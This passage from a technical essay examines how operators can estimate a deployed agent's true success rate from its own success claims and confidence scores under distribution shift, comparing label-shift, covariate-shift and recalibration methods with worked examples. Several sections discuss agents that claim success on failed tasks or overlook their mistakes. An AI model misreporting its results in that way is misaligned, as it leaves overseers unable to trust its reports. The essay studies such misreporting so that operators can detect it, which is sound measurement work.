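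Garg and colleagues analyse a simple case in which the balance holds. A classifier uses one reliable cue and another that merely tends to accompany the right class. If the second cue is misleading more often but nothing else changes, ATC estimates the accuracy correctly. It can overestimate the accuracy if the reliable cue also gets weaker.

ATC was a large improvement in 2022. The next table shows average errors in percentage points for image classifiers, after temperature scaling on the source data. The third column shows the estimator from the beginning of this section, which weights source outcomes by confidence.

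| Test images | Average confidence | Importance weighting by confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected photos and sketches | 6.0 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, artificially corrupted | 11.9 | 10.2 | 3.9 |
| Living-17, same kinds of animal as in training | 10.5 | 11.1 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new kinds of animal | 26.1 | 27.0 | 11.4 |

The errors in the middle columns show that confidence levels did not keep their meaning in these tests, least of all when a class contained animals the classifier had never seen. ATC had smaller errors throughout but was still 11 points off with the unseen animals. On the census data, the order was reversed, and ATC did little better than assuming that nothing had changed. The classifiers in both studies are much simpler than today's agents, so neither ranking is much evidence of how ATC would do on agents' reports.

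### Testing methods under both kinds of shift

Moreo ran the most direct comparison, testing methods from several fields under both kinds of shift. For covariate shift, he used reviews from IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp. He trained three language models on reviews from one site to recognise positive ones, then tested them on sets of 250 reviews in which the share from another site rose from 0% to 100%. For label shift, he used ten tabular datasets and four types of classifier, and drew test sets of 250 records with a random share of positives between 0% and 100%.

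| What to estimate | Best under covariate shift | Best under label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Class shares | TransCal | KDEy |
| Calibrated scores | Difference of confidence; averaging calibrated scores | Saerens method; DMCal |
| Accuracy | Difference of confidence; ATC; averaging calibrated scores | LEAP; difference of confidence |

TransCal recalibrates scores with importance weights. KDEy, DMCal and LEAP are all based on label shift. Difference of confidence uses resampled source data to learn how accuracy changes with average confidence.

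For estimating class shares, the ranking of methods under covariate shift was almost the reverse of the ranking under label shift. TransCal came first under covariate shift and last of thirteen methods under label shift. The standard label shift methods, including the Saerens method, tended to do worse under covariate shift than counting the classifier's decisions. Moreo concludes that one should be "pretty sure about the type of shift at play" before choosing a method.

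However, TransCal may have estimated the class share well under covariate shift mainly because its estimates barely differ from the source share. All three review collections contain equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so the true share stayed close to 50% in every covariate shift test. Always answering 50% would have been off by only about 2.5 points on average. Under label shift, that answer would be off by 25 points, and TransCal's average errors on the individual datasets were 15 to 24 points.

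Difference of confidence was the only method that did fairly well at all three tasks under both shifts. But for the label shift tests, Moreo trained it on source samples with varying class shares, so its training already reflected the kind of shift it would be tested on. He acknowledges that this may have been an advantage. An operator would have to guess which kind of shift to simulate in training.

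### Asking what causes what

Since the reports fit both assumptions, the operator has to choose on other grounds. One rule of thumb, from Schölkopf and others and also followed by Moreo, is to assume covariate shift when predicting effects from causes and label shift when predicting causes from effects. The reasoning is that a cause can become more or less common without changing how it produces its effect, so the probability to carry over is that of the effect given the cause.

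When a coding agent states its confidence before it starts, success can't have caused the report. The ticket influences both, so there is a good case for assuming covariate shift with the full ticket as the covariate. But a score of 0.9 may not mean the same success rate on new tickets, since the agent may have overlooked whatever makes them hard.

A report after the work is more like a symptom. An agent that sees the error message from a failed test may not claim success, and this is as likely in deployment as in testing if failures are equally visible. That is a reason to prefer label shift. But a task's difficulty can affect both the chance of failure and the chance that the agent notices it, as in the long-task example, where neither assumption held for the reports. I expect this to be common in agent work, because a long task gives the agent more chances to make a mistake without noticing.

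### Differences that the model cannot see

Weighting by task length worked in that example because the operator could observe length. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) studies what happens when the relevant difference is not observed. That difference may be something outside the text, such as who wrote it, or something in the text that is missing from the numerical representation the adjustment uses.

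Lin and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on competition mathematics. The source data were problems from MATH, a public benchmark that the model had probably seen in training. The deployment data were altered versions of such problems from a later benchmark, MATH-Perturb. One set changed only surface details such as the numbers, and the other changed the logic needed for a solution. They combined importance weights with a model that predicts the loss (a measure of error) on each problem. The adjusted estimate was too optimistic on both sets, especially when the logic had changed. Most of the text representations they tried were almost the same for the original problems and those with changed logic, so the weights were all close to 1 and the adjustment corrected almost nothing. A developer whose source data come from a public test suite could have the same problem.

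Lin and colleagues also give a limit on how wrong such an estimate can be:

error ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

The operator can calculate σ, which measures how poorly the observed variables predict the outcome, and ν, which measures how uneven the weights are. The other three quantities depend on the unseen variables. C_Y measures how much these variables would improve the prediction of the outcome, C_D measures how much they would change the weights, and ρ measures how closely those two effects are correlated.

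If task length were unobserved in the example above, σ × ν would be 0.33 and C_Y × C_D would be 0.54. With ρ at its maximum of 1, the limit is 18 points, almost exactly the actual error. The operator would know the 0.33 but not the 0.54, and could still say that the estimate may be off by 3.3 points for every 0.1 in the product of the three unknown terms. To judge what values are plausible, Lin and colleagues suggest leaving out an observed variable and measuring how strong its influence would have been. This helps only if the unobserved variables are no more important than the observed ones.

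## Recalibrating single confidence scores when the overall success rate is known

An operator sometimes learns the overall success rate from another source, such as a count of refunds or an industry figure, without learning which tasks succeeded. They may still want to know how likely each task is to have succeeded.

Suppose the operator in the claims example knows that 6,000 of the 10,000 deployment tasks succeeded and that the model claimed success on 7,300. These figures give the totals in the table but don't determine its four cells, so anywhere from 3,300 to 6,000 of the claims could be true. The share of claims that are right could therefore be anywhere from 45% to 82%.

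Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, notes that machine-learning researchers have seldom studied how to recalibrate individual scores to a known overall rate. In banking, analysts routinely adjust borrowers' estimated chances of default to a forecast of the overall default rate. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, compares several methods and stresses that the problem has no unique solution.

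### Different corrections with the same average

In deployment, the three-level model rated 30% of tasks low, 30% medium and 40% high. Suppose the operator knows that half of all tasks succeeded. The old scores of 44%, 80% and 92% average 74%, so they are too high overall. But the overall success rate alone does not determine the rate for tasks rated high. That rate could be anywhere from 50% to 100%, even if a higher rating still never means a lower success rate.

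*Capped scaling* multiplies every score s by the same number t and replaces any result above 1 with 1:

new score = min(t × s, 1).

The operator multiplies every score by a factor t, chosen so that the new scores average 50%. The original scores average 74.3%, so t is 0.50/0.743 = 0.67, and the score for high ratings drops from 92% to 62%.

Here, the label-shift formula of Saerens and colleagues divides the odds of success by four. High ratings then get a 75% probability of success, 13 percentage points more than under capped scaling.

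Scaling also gives a different answer if the operator scales the chance of failure, as credit analysts do with the chance of default. The chance of failure then rises by a factor of 2.2, except at low ratings, where it is capped at 100%.

| Correction | Low | Medium | High | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 80% | 92% | 74% |
| Capped scaling of success | 30% | 54% | 62% | 50% |
| Label-shift formula | 17% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
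| Capped scaling of failure | 0% | 56% | 83% | 50% |

Of the 4,000 highly rated tasks in a batch of 10,000, about 1,510 failed according to the second row, 1,000 according to the third and 680 according to the fourth.

### What the corrections assume about ranking

All three corrections keep the ratings in the same order, but they make different assumptions about how well that order separates successes from failures. This separation is again measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random success outscores a random failure, with ties counting half. The curve plots the true-claim rate against the false-claim rate at every possible cutoff. In the source data, counting only high ratings as claims gives a true-claim rate of 60% and a false-claim rate of 20%, and counting medium ratings too gives 90% and 50%. The area under the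 curve through these points is 76%.

An operator can't measure the AUROC in deployment without outcomes, but can calculate the AUROC that each set of corrected scores implies. A task with a corrected score of 75% counts as three quarters of a success and one quarter of a failure, and the rest of the calculation is the same as before. The implied AUROC is 64% for capped scaling of success, 76% for the label-shift formula and 87% for capped scaling of failure.

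So the first correction assumes that the ratings have become less informative, and the last that they have become much more informative. Label shift preserves the AUROC because the distribution of scores stays the same among successes and among failures. If the AUROC had fallen to 50%, the right score for every task would be the overall success rate.

### When the label-shift formula misses the total

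The label-shift formula's scores averaged to the known rate of 50% only because the ratings in this example were exactly those label shift predicts. If the known rate were 60%, the formula would give scores of 23%, 60% and 82%, which average 57.7%. Under label shift, a 60% success rate would produce 26% low ratings and 44% high ones, but the observed shares are 30% and 40%. Unless sampling error explains the difference, either the known rate is wrong or label shift doesn't hold.

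The operator can still reach the total by choosing whatever shift in the log-odds makes the scores average 60%:

new log-odds = old log-odds + b.

Here the odds must be multiplied by 0.43, which changes the scores to 25%, 63% and 84%. This is the correction under factorizable joint shift, for which Tasche (2022) derived a general formula in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*. That assumption alone does not determine the success rate, but when the overall rate is known, it gives a single correction.

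Any factorizable joint shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift (Tasche, 2026). In the example, a known rate of 50% corresponds to pure label shift. A known rate of 74.3% would leave the old scores unchanged, which corresponds to covariate shift, and rates in between combine the two. For any known rate between 0% and 100%, some value of b will match it, so a match is no evidence that the assumption is true.

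Political analysts call the same correction the "logit shift". They have a score for each voter's chance of supporting a party and learn the vote totals after the election, but individual votes stay secret. *Recalibration of Predictive Models as Approximate Probabilistic Updates* (Rosenman and Olivella, 2021) gives two justifications for it. Of all sets of scores with the right total, the shifted scores are closest to the originals, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. They also approximate each voter's probability given the total well, if the original scores were right and the total differed from their sum only by chance. The second justification doesn't help the operator here, because with 10,000 independent tasks, chance would typically move the success rate by about 0.4 points, far less than the 14-point gap between 74% and 60%.

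A single shift also can't represent a change confined to one group. Rosenman and Olivella give the example of the Democrats' weak result among Hispanic voters in 2020. Suppose an agent assigns every task a confidence score of 80%, half the tasks come from a new customer, and the overall success rate falls to 60%. The correction lowers every score to 60%, but the agent may succeed on 80% of the old customer's tasks and only 40% of the new customer's.

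Totals for each customer would solve that problem. In *A Unified Bayesian Model for Voter Turnout Estimation*, Niitsoo, Rebane and Jüristo (2026) write that turnout researchers currently apply a separate shift to each region. They call this ad hoc, partly because it doesn't preserve the original estimates' uncertainty intervals. They instead fit survey answers and official totals in one model. For the 2023 Estonian election, the joint model did about as well as the simple shifts.

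### Matching the ranking quality as well

*A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation* (Scott, 2018) introduced a broader assumption, *covariate shift with posterior drift*, which requires only that the new chance of success be a strictly increasing function of the old one. The label-shift formula and the log-odds shift satisfy this assumption, as does scaling when no score reaches the cap.

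The assumption is still strong if the operator has only the model's score, because it requires tasks with the same score to have the same chance of success in deployment. The earlier example with short and long tasks violates this assumption.

The assumption doesn't determine which increasing function to use. Tasche's 2025 paper therefore chooses a family of functions with two adjustable numbers, such as a and b in the Platt scaling formula (new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b). Instead of fitting them to labelled data, Tasche sets them so that two conditions hold:

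1. The new scores average the known success rate.
2. The AUROC they imply equals the AUROC in the source data.

Tasche calls this *quasi moment matching*. For the three-level model with a known rate of 50%, it gives the same result as the label-shift formula, which already meets both conditions. The argument for the second condition is that the AUROC doesn't depend on the share of successes, so it may stay the same when that share changes. But this is still an anchoring assumption, and it can't be confirmed using unchecked tasks.

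Tasche illustrates the methods with borrowers on a 17-grade rating scale. In the source data, the default rate is 1% and the AUROC is 80.2%. The new borrowers have a known default rate of 5% and are spread much more widely over the grades.

| Method | Average chance of default | Implied AUROC | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped scaling | 5.0% | 95.0% | 0.132 |
| Label-shift formula | 6.0% | 93.0% | 0.160 |
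| Factorizable joint shift | 5.0% | 93.2% | 0.142 |
| Quasi moment matching (five versions) | 4.9–5.0% | 79.9–80.3% | 0.179–0.192 |

The first three methods treat the wider spread of grades as a sign that the ratings separate good borrowers from bad ones better than before. Quasi moment matching doesn't make that assumption, so the default probabilities it estimates rise less steeply from the best grade to the worst.

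The last column stands in for the rules that determine how much capital a bank must hold against its loans. Like the square root, these rules are roughly concave, so the required capital rises more slowly as the chance of default grows. For the same average chance of default, a lower AUROC generally means more capital. Tasche wants to avoid underestimating the capital and concludes that quasi moment matching can give "appropriately conservative results". The example doesn't specify which new borrowers default, so it can't show which method is most accurate.

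For an operator who relies on high scores, preserving the AUROC is cautious only compared with methods that assume it has improved. If the ranking has become worse, quasi moment matching still overestimates the chance of success on the highest-scoring tasks. The coding agents tested by Kaddour and colleagues gave scores that barely separated working patches from failing ones, so properly corrected scores would mostly be close to the overall success rate.

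### Tests with real loans and infections

Some evidence suggests that ranking can survive a large change in the overall rate. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 2013 LendingClub loans and tested them on 2016 loans. The default rate rose from 15.6% to 23.3%, but the AUROC stayed between 61% and 66%. Shifting the log-odds to match the new default rate reduced the average calibration error from 7–8 points to 0.5–3 points. The cause of the higher default rate is unclear, since the data include only loans whose outcome was already settled.

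In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) tested the label-shift formula on predictions of antibiotic resistance. They trained models on data from three hospital systems and applied them to a fourth, using the fourth system's actual resistance rate as the known total. The calibration error fell in 15 of 20 cases, and its average dropped from 4.4 to 3.3 points. In the five cases where the resistance rate differed from that in the training data by at least three points, the average fell from 6.1 to 3.7 points, though one case did not improve.

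Both teams took the overall rate from the outcomes of the population they were correcting. A refund count or an industry figure is less reliable. Refunds, for example, reflect only the failures that customers complained about, so a success rate based on them is probably too high. In the three-level example, an operator who believes that the rate is 55% when it is 50% would put the top score at 80% instead of 75%.

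### Letting high scores through unchecked

People often want accurate single scores so that they can check fewer answers. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, describe a bank that passes a customer's message to a human whenever the model sorting it is less than 90% confident. They tested Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a given list of options. On a dataset of hateful and offensive posts, Jev was at least 90% confident on 45.5% of the items, but only 67.4% of those answers were correct.

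Even when the overall success rate is known, the right cutoff depends on how the scores are recalibrated. When the success rate falls from 80% to 50%, the label-shift formula implies that tasks with an old score of 97.3% now succeed 90% of the time. An operator who requires 90% could raise the cutoff to 97.3% and still let some tasks through unchecked. With the capped scaling used above, even an old score of 100% becomes 67%, so every task would need checking.

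If the scores rank tasks badly, no choice of cutoff helps much. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared ways of scoring the answers of a small language model, about 80% of which were correct. The model's own scores had an average calibration error of only 7 points, but they ranked answers little better than chance. A cutoff of 50% let nearly everything through, and 82% of the accepted answers were correct. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state had a calibration error of 22 points, but with the same cutoff, 95% of the answers it accepted were correct, and it accepted 76% of all correct answers.

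Recalibrating with an increasing function could improve the classifier's scores, because they already rank the answers well, but it can't correct the ranking given by the model's own scores, because an increasing function preserves order. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) makes the related point that if a score doesn't distinguish between two answers, no function of that score can distinguish between them.

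Matching the known overall rate can even make a fixed cutoff more dangerous if that rate is better than the old scores imply, because more cases then look safe enough to skip review. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, using a model that predicts whether lung cancer patients will die within two years. They applied it to 123 patients with a lower death rate than the source data and shifted the log-odds to match the death rate in a labelled subset. A standard procedure designed to keep the overall error rate at or below 10% then set a cutoff for clearing patients without human review.

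Before the shift, the system sent every patient to review. Afterwards it sent only 42.5%, but it cleared 39% of the patients who went on to die. The overall error rate rose only from 8.3% to 9.0%, because most patients survived and the average mainly reflected them. With a second model, the shift made almost no difference. Only 28 patients in the whole group died, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

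## How the corrections fail, and which failures unlabelled data can reveal

The Rogan-Gladen correction and the Saerens method both assume that a deployed model reports on its successes and its failures as it did in testing. When this assumption is wrong, the methods usually still return a plausible success rate.

### A changed false-claim rate

In the claims example, the model claimed success on 73% of deployment tasks. The correction turned this into a success rate of 60%, using the false-claim rate of 40% from testing. Suppose the true-claim rate is still 95% but the false-claim rate has changed:

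| False-claim rate in deployment | True success rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 60% |
| 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 47% | 54% | 60% |
| 60% | 37% | 60% |
| 70% | 12% | 60% |

The false-claim rate could rise if the agent gets new instructions to sound confident, or if customers' projects lack the automatic tests that used to alert it to its mistakes. A seven-point rise causes a six-point error, which is larger than the sampling margin of ±5.4 points.

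If the false-claim rate has changed by Δ0 since testing and the true-claim rate by Δ1, then

corrected rate − true rate = [ (1 − θ)Δ0 + θΔ1 ] / (f1 − f0),

where θ is the true success rate and f1 and f0 are the old claim rates. For the row with a 60% false-claim rate, this gives 0.63 × 0.20 / 0.55, or 23 points. A change in the false-claim rate therefore does most harm when the model fails often. Changes in the two rates can cancel out, but a model that becomes readier to claim success in general raises both, and the errors add up.

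### A changed mix of tasks

The false-claim rate can also change when the model behaves exactly as before on every kind of task. Suppose the developer tested an agent on equal numbers of easy and hard tasks:

| | Success rate | True-claim rate | False-claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 90% | 95% | 60% |
| Hard tasks | 40% | 95% | 20% |

The agent failed 50 easy tasks and 300 hard ones out of 1,000 test tasks, so the pooled false-claim rate is 26%. In deployment, 90% of tasks are hard, the true success rate is 45%, and the agent claims success on 54% of tasks. The pooled correction gives 41% because the pooled false-claim rate is higher than the agent's rate in deployment. If 90% of tasks were easy instead, the correction would give 89% when the true rate is 85%. In the earlier example with short and long tasks, the error was in the opposite direction because the model made more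 false claims on the harder tasks.

An operator who knows the type of each task can correct the claims separately. The agent claims success on 91.5% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, so the corrected rates are

(0.915 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60) = 90% and (0.50 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 40%.

With one easy task for every nine hard ones, the correct overall rate is 45%, which this method gives. It would still give the correct rate if the success rate on hard tasks had also dropped, but carrying over the old rates of 90% and 40% would not.

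### Sparse joint shift

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, generalise this idea. Under *sparse joint shift*, the outcome and a few features of the input may change together in any way, as long as the remaining features keep their distribution given the outcome and the shifted features:

P(other features | shifted features, Y) = Q(other features | shifted features, Y).

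In the example, the task type is the shifted feature and the success claim is one of the other features. Label shift is the special case in which no feature shifts. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) points out that the broader assumption allows both the probability of each outcome given the features and the distribution of features given the outcome to change.

The operator does not need to know in advance which features have shifted. SEES, a method by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, reweights the source data to match the deployment inputs, using weights that depend only on the outcome and a few features. In one test on records of people tested for COVID-19, they raised the share of positive results from 40% to 80% among older people and to 50% among younger people. This changed a classifier's accuracy by 15.5 points. SEES estimated a change of 16.7 points, black box shift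 estimation 26.3 and a covariate shift method 1.6.

That simulation satisfied sparse joint shift by construction. The researchers also used three real datasets split by state or by year, where nobody had arranged the shift. The table gives the typical error in the estimated change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Dataset | SEES (two versions) | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
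| Employment | 2.9 and 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income | 1.9 and 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance | 1.7 and 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

SEES did better in almost every comparison, though its gain over the simpler label shift method was small on the insurance data. It did slightly worse than that method when only the outcome shares had changed.

SEES can work only if the features that haven't shifted still distinguish the outcomes, whichever features the operator suspects. Chen, Zaharia and Zou prove that without a condition of this kind, some shifts have more than one explanation. This can easily happen to an operator who has recorded only the task type and the success claim. Suppose hard tasks rise from 50% to 60% of the mix in the example above, and nothing else changes. A second explanation fits the same data:

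| | Task mix has shifted | Claims have shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that are easy, with a claim | 37% | 37% |
| Share of all tasks that are hard, with a claim | 30% | 30% |
| False-claim rate | 24% | 45% |
| Success rate | 60% | 41% |

In the second explanation, the claim is the shifted feature. The share of hard tasks within each combination of claim and outcome is the same as in testing, but the agent fails more often and claims success on more of its failures. Both explanations satisfy sparse joint shift with one shifted feature, so the operator needs other grounds for assuming that the claims have not shifted.

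### Tasks and outcomes missing from the source data

Correcting each type separately doesn't work for a type that never came up in testing. Suppose 20% of the tickets in the claims example involve a new tool, and the model always fails on these but always claims success. If the old error rates still hold for the other tickets, the true success rate is 38%, not 60%.

Lecestre's robustness result limits the damage when such tasks are rare, but does not reveal how many there are. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, ask when unlabelled data can reveal it. Under *open-set label shift*, the known classes keep their input distributions while a new class with an unknown distribution may appear. They prove that the class shares are identifiable only if there is some set of inputs that the new class never produces and that is enough to tell the known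 classes apart. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. Either of two stronger conditions is sufficient:

- The new class has no inputs in common with the known classes, whose own distributions are linearly independent.
- Each known class has some inputs that no other class produces, old or new.

The three-level model shows how such knowledge would help. The Saerens method gave 55% instead of 50% when 5% of the tasks were of a new kind that the model always rated high. But if the operator knows that the new tasks never get a low or medium rating, they can calculate from the shares of those two ratings (28.5% each) that 47.5% of all tasks are successes of known kinds, 47.5% are failures of known kinds and 5% are new. The success rate on the new tasks remains unknown. In practice, a model uses the same confidence scale for every task, so an operator could rarely rule out particular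 ratings for tasks nobody has tested. The inputs are a better way to detect new kinds of task, since a new programming language, for example, is easy to spot in the tickets.

Liu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping*, studied the reverse problem, a known class that is absent from the deployment labels. They trained a classifier on patients with six recorded tumour subtypes, then applied it to two groups of patients whose records follow a standard with only five. The sixth subtype, claudin-low, therefore makes up 0% of the labels in both groups, but the Saerens method estimated its share at 7.5% and 7.2%, not far below the 9.5% in the training data. In the larger group, excluding claudin-low from the method's possible classes raised classification accuracy from 76% to 81%.

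The method probably failed here because label shift did not hold. In the larger group, the classifier assigned 22% of the tumours recorded as basal-like to claudin-low. The six-class standard might also have called some of these claudin-low, in which case "basal-like" covers a different set of tumours in the two standards. In simulations, Liu and colleagues tested a simple rule that declares a class absent when its estimated share is close to zero. On a measure that combines missed classes and false alarms, the rule scored 0.995 out of 1 when nothing else had changed, but 0.54 when the inputs and the other class shares had also shifted strongly. They advise taking the list of classes from the documentation, but add that their results do not prove that every possible method would fail.

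An agent's developer and its customers can disagree about labels in a similar way. Suppose the developer counts a patch as a success when the tests pass, but the customer does so only when the bug is gone. Some patches that the customer counts as failures will then be successes by the developer's standard, and the agent's claims about them will look like its claims about successes.

### What the reports themselves can reveal

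When the model reports only whether it succeeded, deployment data supply one number, the share of tasks on which it claims success. The correction needs that number to estimate the success rate, which leaves no other data for testing the assumption. Only an estimate below 0% or above 100% can count against it. None of the changes in this section's first table produces such an estimate, because the share of claims is 73% throughout.

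The same is true of a classifier with more classes if the operator uses only its decisions, because there are as many unknown shares as outputs. An impossible result then includes a negative share.

Confidence scores with three or more levels can be used to check the label-shift assumption. With K levels, the shares of each score in deployment provide K − 1 independent numbers, since they must add up to 100%. Estimating the success rate uses one of these, which leaves K − 2 checks. The three-level model has one check, based on its medium ratings. In testing, it gave a medium rating to 30% of its successes and 30% of its failures, so under label shift the share of medium ratings must be 30% at every success rate. If the share is 37% in a large deployment, something other than the success rate has changed.

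*Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* (Vaz, Izbicki and Stern, 2018) develops a formal test of whether the deployment scores could be a mixture of the two classes' old scores. It tests only the weaker version of label shift, which concerns the scores and not the whole input.

The smallest change the check can detect depends mainly on the source data. With 800 labelled successes and 200 labelled failures, as in the claims example, the predicted share of medium ratings has a standard error of 1.8 points when half the deployment tasks succeed. Even with 10,000 deployment tasks, any observed share between about 26% and 34% would pass a test at the usual 5% level. More unlabelled tasks would hardly narrow that range.

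A failed check doesn't necessarily make the estimate wrong. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (Lang and Liu, 2025) assumes that each input can become more or less common within a class, but by the same factor in every class. Suppose the three-level model now gives medium ratings more often whatever the outcome, and the deployment shares are 27% low, 37% medium and 36% high. If the success rate is 50%, these shares fit this assumption, with a factor of 0.9 for low and high ratings and 1.23 for medium ones. The Saerens method still gives 50%, but matrix inversion gives 40% if only high ratings count as claims and 57.5% if medium ratings count too.

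This flexibility removes the remaining checks, however. If the common factors can take any values, then for any observed shares that give a Saerens estimate strictly between 0% and 100%, some set of factors makes that estimate exactly right. Under Lang and Liu's assumption, an estimate that has failed the check may therefore still be right, but we can no longer use the reports to show that it is wrong.

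### A violation that passes every check

Passing the check is weak evidence for label shift. Suppose the three-level model still rates its successes as before, but its failures now look better:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes, in testing and deployment | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Failures, in testing | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Failures, in deployment | 35% | 30% | 35% |

If the true success rate is 20%, the share of low ratings is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 35% = 30%, and the share of high ratings is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 35% = 40%. Medium ratings make up the other 30%. A success rate of 50% would produce the same shares under label shift, so the check passes and the correction gives an estimate of 50%.

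The corrected scores are wrong too:

| Rating | Corrected chance of success | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17% | 7% |
| Medium | 50% | 20% |
| High | 75% | 30% |

The change in the failures' ratings is not an exotic one. It is what would happen if the model began to overlook three eighths of its failures and rated them as it rates its successes, while continuing to rate the other five eighths as before:

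5/8 × (50%, 30%, 20%) + 3/8 × (10%, 30%, 60%) = (35%, 30%, 35%).

The correction treats the overlooked failures as successes. They make up 3/8 of the 80% of tasks that failed, or 30% of all tasks, so the corrected success rate is 50% when the true rate is 20%. A scale with a hundred levels would not help, because no level can distinguish successes from failures that are rated exactly like them. The K − 2 checks can therefore detect a model that has started to use its scale differently, but not one that has simply become worse at noticing its mistakes. The second problem is likely to be more serious for someone relying on an agent's reports.

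### Tests that use the inputs or the outcomes

The two-sample test of Lipton and colleagues compares a model's outputs on source data with its outputs in deployment. They prove that, under label shift and with an invertible confusion matrix, the two sets of outputs have the same distribution if and only if the class shares are the same. In the claims example, the drop from 84% to 73% is about nine standard errors, so the test would clearly detect a change. Like the likelihood test for the Saerens method, however, it could not show the cause.

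A passed test is just as ambiguous. If the false-claim rate rose from 40% to 70% and the success rate fell from 80% to 56%, the share of claims in deployment could still be 84%, and the test would find nothing. Lipton and colleagues note that identical outputs do not imply identical distributions.

In an appendix, they propose a different test of the label shift assumption itself. The operator weights the source tasks by the estimated change in each outcome's share, then compares them with the deployment tasks on any recorded feature of the inputs. If label shift holds, the remaining difference should be no larger than sampling error. This test would expose the changed mix of easy and hard tasks. Source tasks weighted to the pooled correction's 41% success rate would be 63% hard, but 90% of the deployment tasks are hard.

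The test may also expose overlooked failures, depending on what the operator has recorded. For example, if the agent overlooks failures mainly on long tickets, the share of long tickets may be higher than label shift predicts. If the overlooked failures resemble successes in every recorded feature, the test will not detect them.

A direct test would compare successes with successes and failures with failures. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) includes one, but it requires known outcomes in both datasets, which the operator lacks. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) uses outcomes that arrive gradually to check an already proposed correction. A positive result confirms that the correction is consistent with the new outcomes but doesn't measure the size of the shift.

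A test of label shift can miss a violation that matters, even when outcomes are available for both the source and target data. Zong, Ma and Van Keilegom (2025), in *Survival Inference with Label-Shifted, Label-Censored Source Data and Unlabeled Target Data*, studied how long transplanted livers lasted in 4,509 privately insured patients and 3,131 patients on public insurance. They tested label shift using the survival records of both groups and got a p-value of 0.104, which they read as support for the assumption. That p-value means only that a difference at least as large as the observed one would occur about one time in ten if label shift held, which does not rule out a meaningful violation.

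They then got better evidence by hiding the survival times of the publicly insured patients, estimating the parameters of a survival model without those times, and comparing the results with estimates from the real outcomes. For five of the seven parameters, the label shift method came closer than the estimates for privately insured patients did. A developer could do the same with two sets of test tasks by hiding the outcomes of one and trying to recover its success rate from the other. The result would apply to deployment only if the two test sets differed in the same way as testing and deployment do.

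## Bounds from weaker assumptions, and agreement among several judges

An operator may doubt that a model's error rates are exactly the same as in testing but be fairly confident that they are not much worse. In the claims example, suppose the operator assumes only that the true-claim rate, 95% in testing, is at least 90% in deployment, and that the false-claim rate, 40% in testing, is at most 60%. Together with the 73% share of claims, these limits give a range of possible success rates instead of a single value.

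### Limits instead of exact error rates

The model claims success on at least 90% of the tasks it completes successfully, so if θ is the success rate, successes with a claim make up at least 0.9θ of all tasks. The model claims success on 73% of all tasks, so θ is at most 0.73/0.9 = 81.1%. It claims success on at most all of its successes and 60% of its failures, so 0.73 ≤ θ + 0.6(1 − θ), and θ is at least 0.13/0.4 = 32.5%.

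Chen and colleagues, whose proof showed that reports alone leave every success rate possible, derive the general form of these bounds. With c for the share of claims, a for the lowest allowed true-claim rate and d for the highest allowed false-claim rate,

(c − d) / (1 − d) ≤ θ ≤ c / a,

with the ends cut off at 0 and 1. Every success rate in this range fits some allowed pair of error rates, so more yes-or-no claims can't narrow it.

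The range contains the true success rate in most of the cases where the Rogan-Gladen correction went wrong, including the one where the false-claim rate rose to 60%. When the false-claim rate was 70%, the operator's limit was wrong, so the range misses the true success rate of 12%.

Much of the range's width comes from allowing the model to have improved. Even with the limits set at the measured 95% and 40%, the range would run from 55% to 77%. An operator who can also rule out large improvements can narrow the original range. For example, a false-claim rate between 30% and 50% and a true-claim rate of at least 90% give 46% to 72%.

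The limits allow perfect reports, so the range always includes the self-reported rate, here 73%. For the same reason, no self-reported rate could show that the limits are wrong.

### Using the whole distribution of scores

Graded scores can narrow the range. Chen and colleagues simulate a model that answers the same yes-or-no question five times about each item, when the true share of positive items is 65%. The score is the fraction of "yes" answers, and it averages 57% over all items. The analyst assumes a minimum average score for positive items and a maximum for negative ones:

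| Assumed average scores | Range from the overall average | Range from the full distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Positives at least 60%, negatives at most 40% | 28.0% to 94.7% | 31.7% to 94.7% |
| Positives at least 70%, negatives at most 30% | 38.3% to 81.2% | 47.9% to 78.4% |

The gain comes from counting the "yes" answers each item received, which rules out both ends of the range. The share of positive items could be 81.2% only if the negative items, the other 18.8%, received no "yes" answers. But only 11.8% of items received none, so some negatives must have received "yes" answers, which leaves too few for the positives to average 70%. The share could be as low as 38.3% only if every positive item received five "yes" answers, and only 20.7% of items did.

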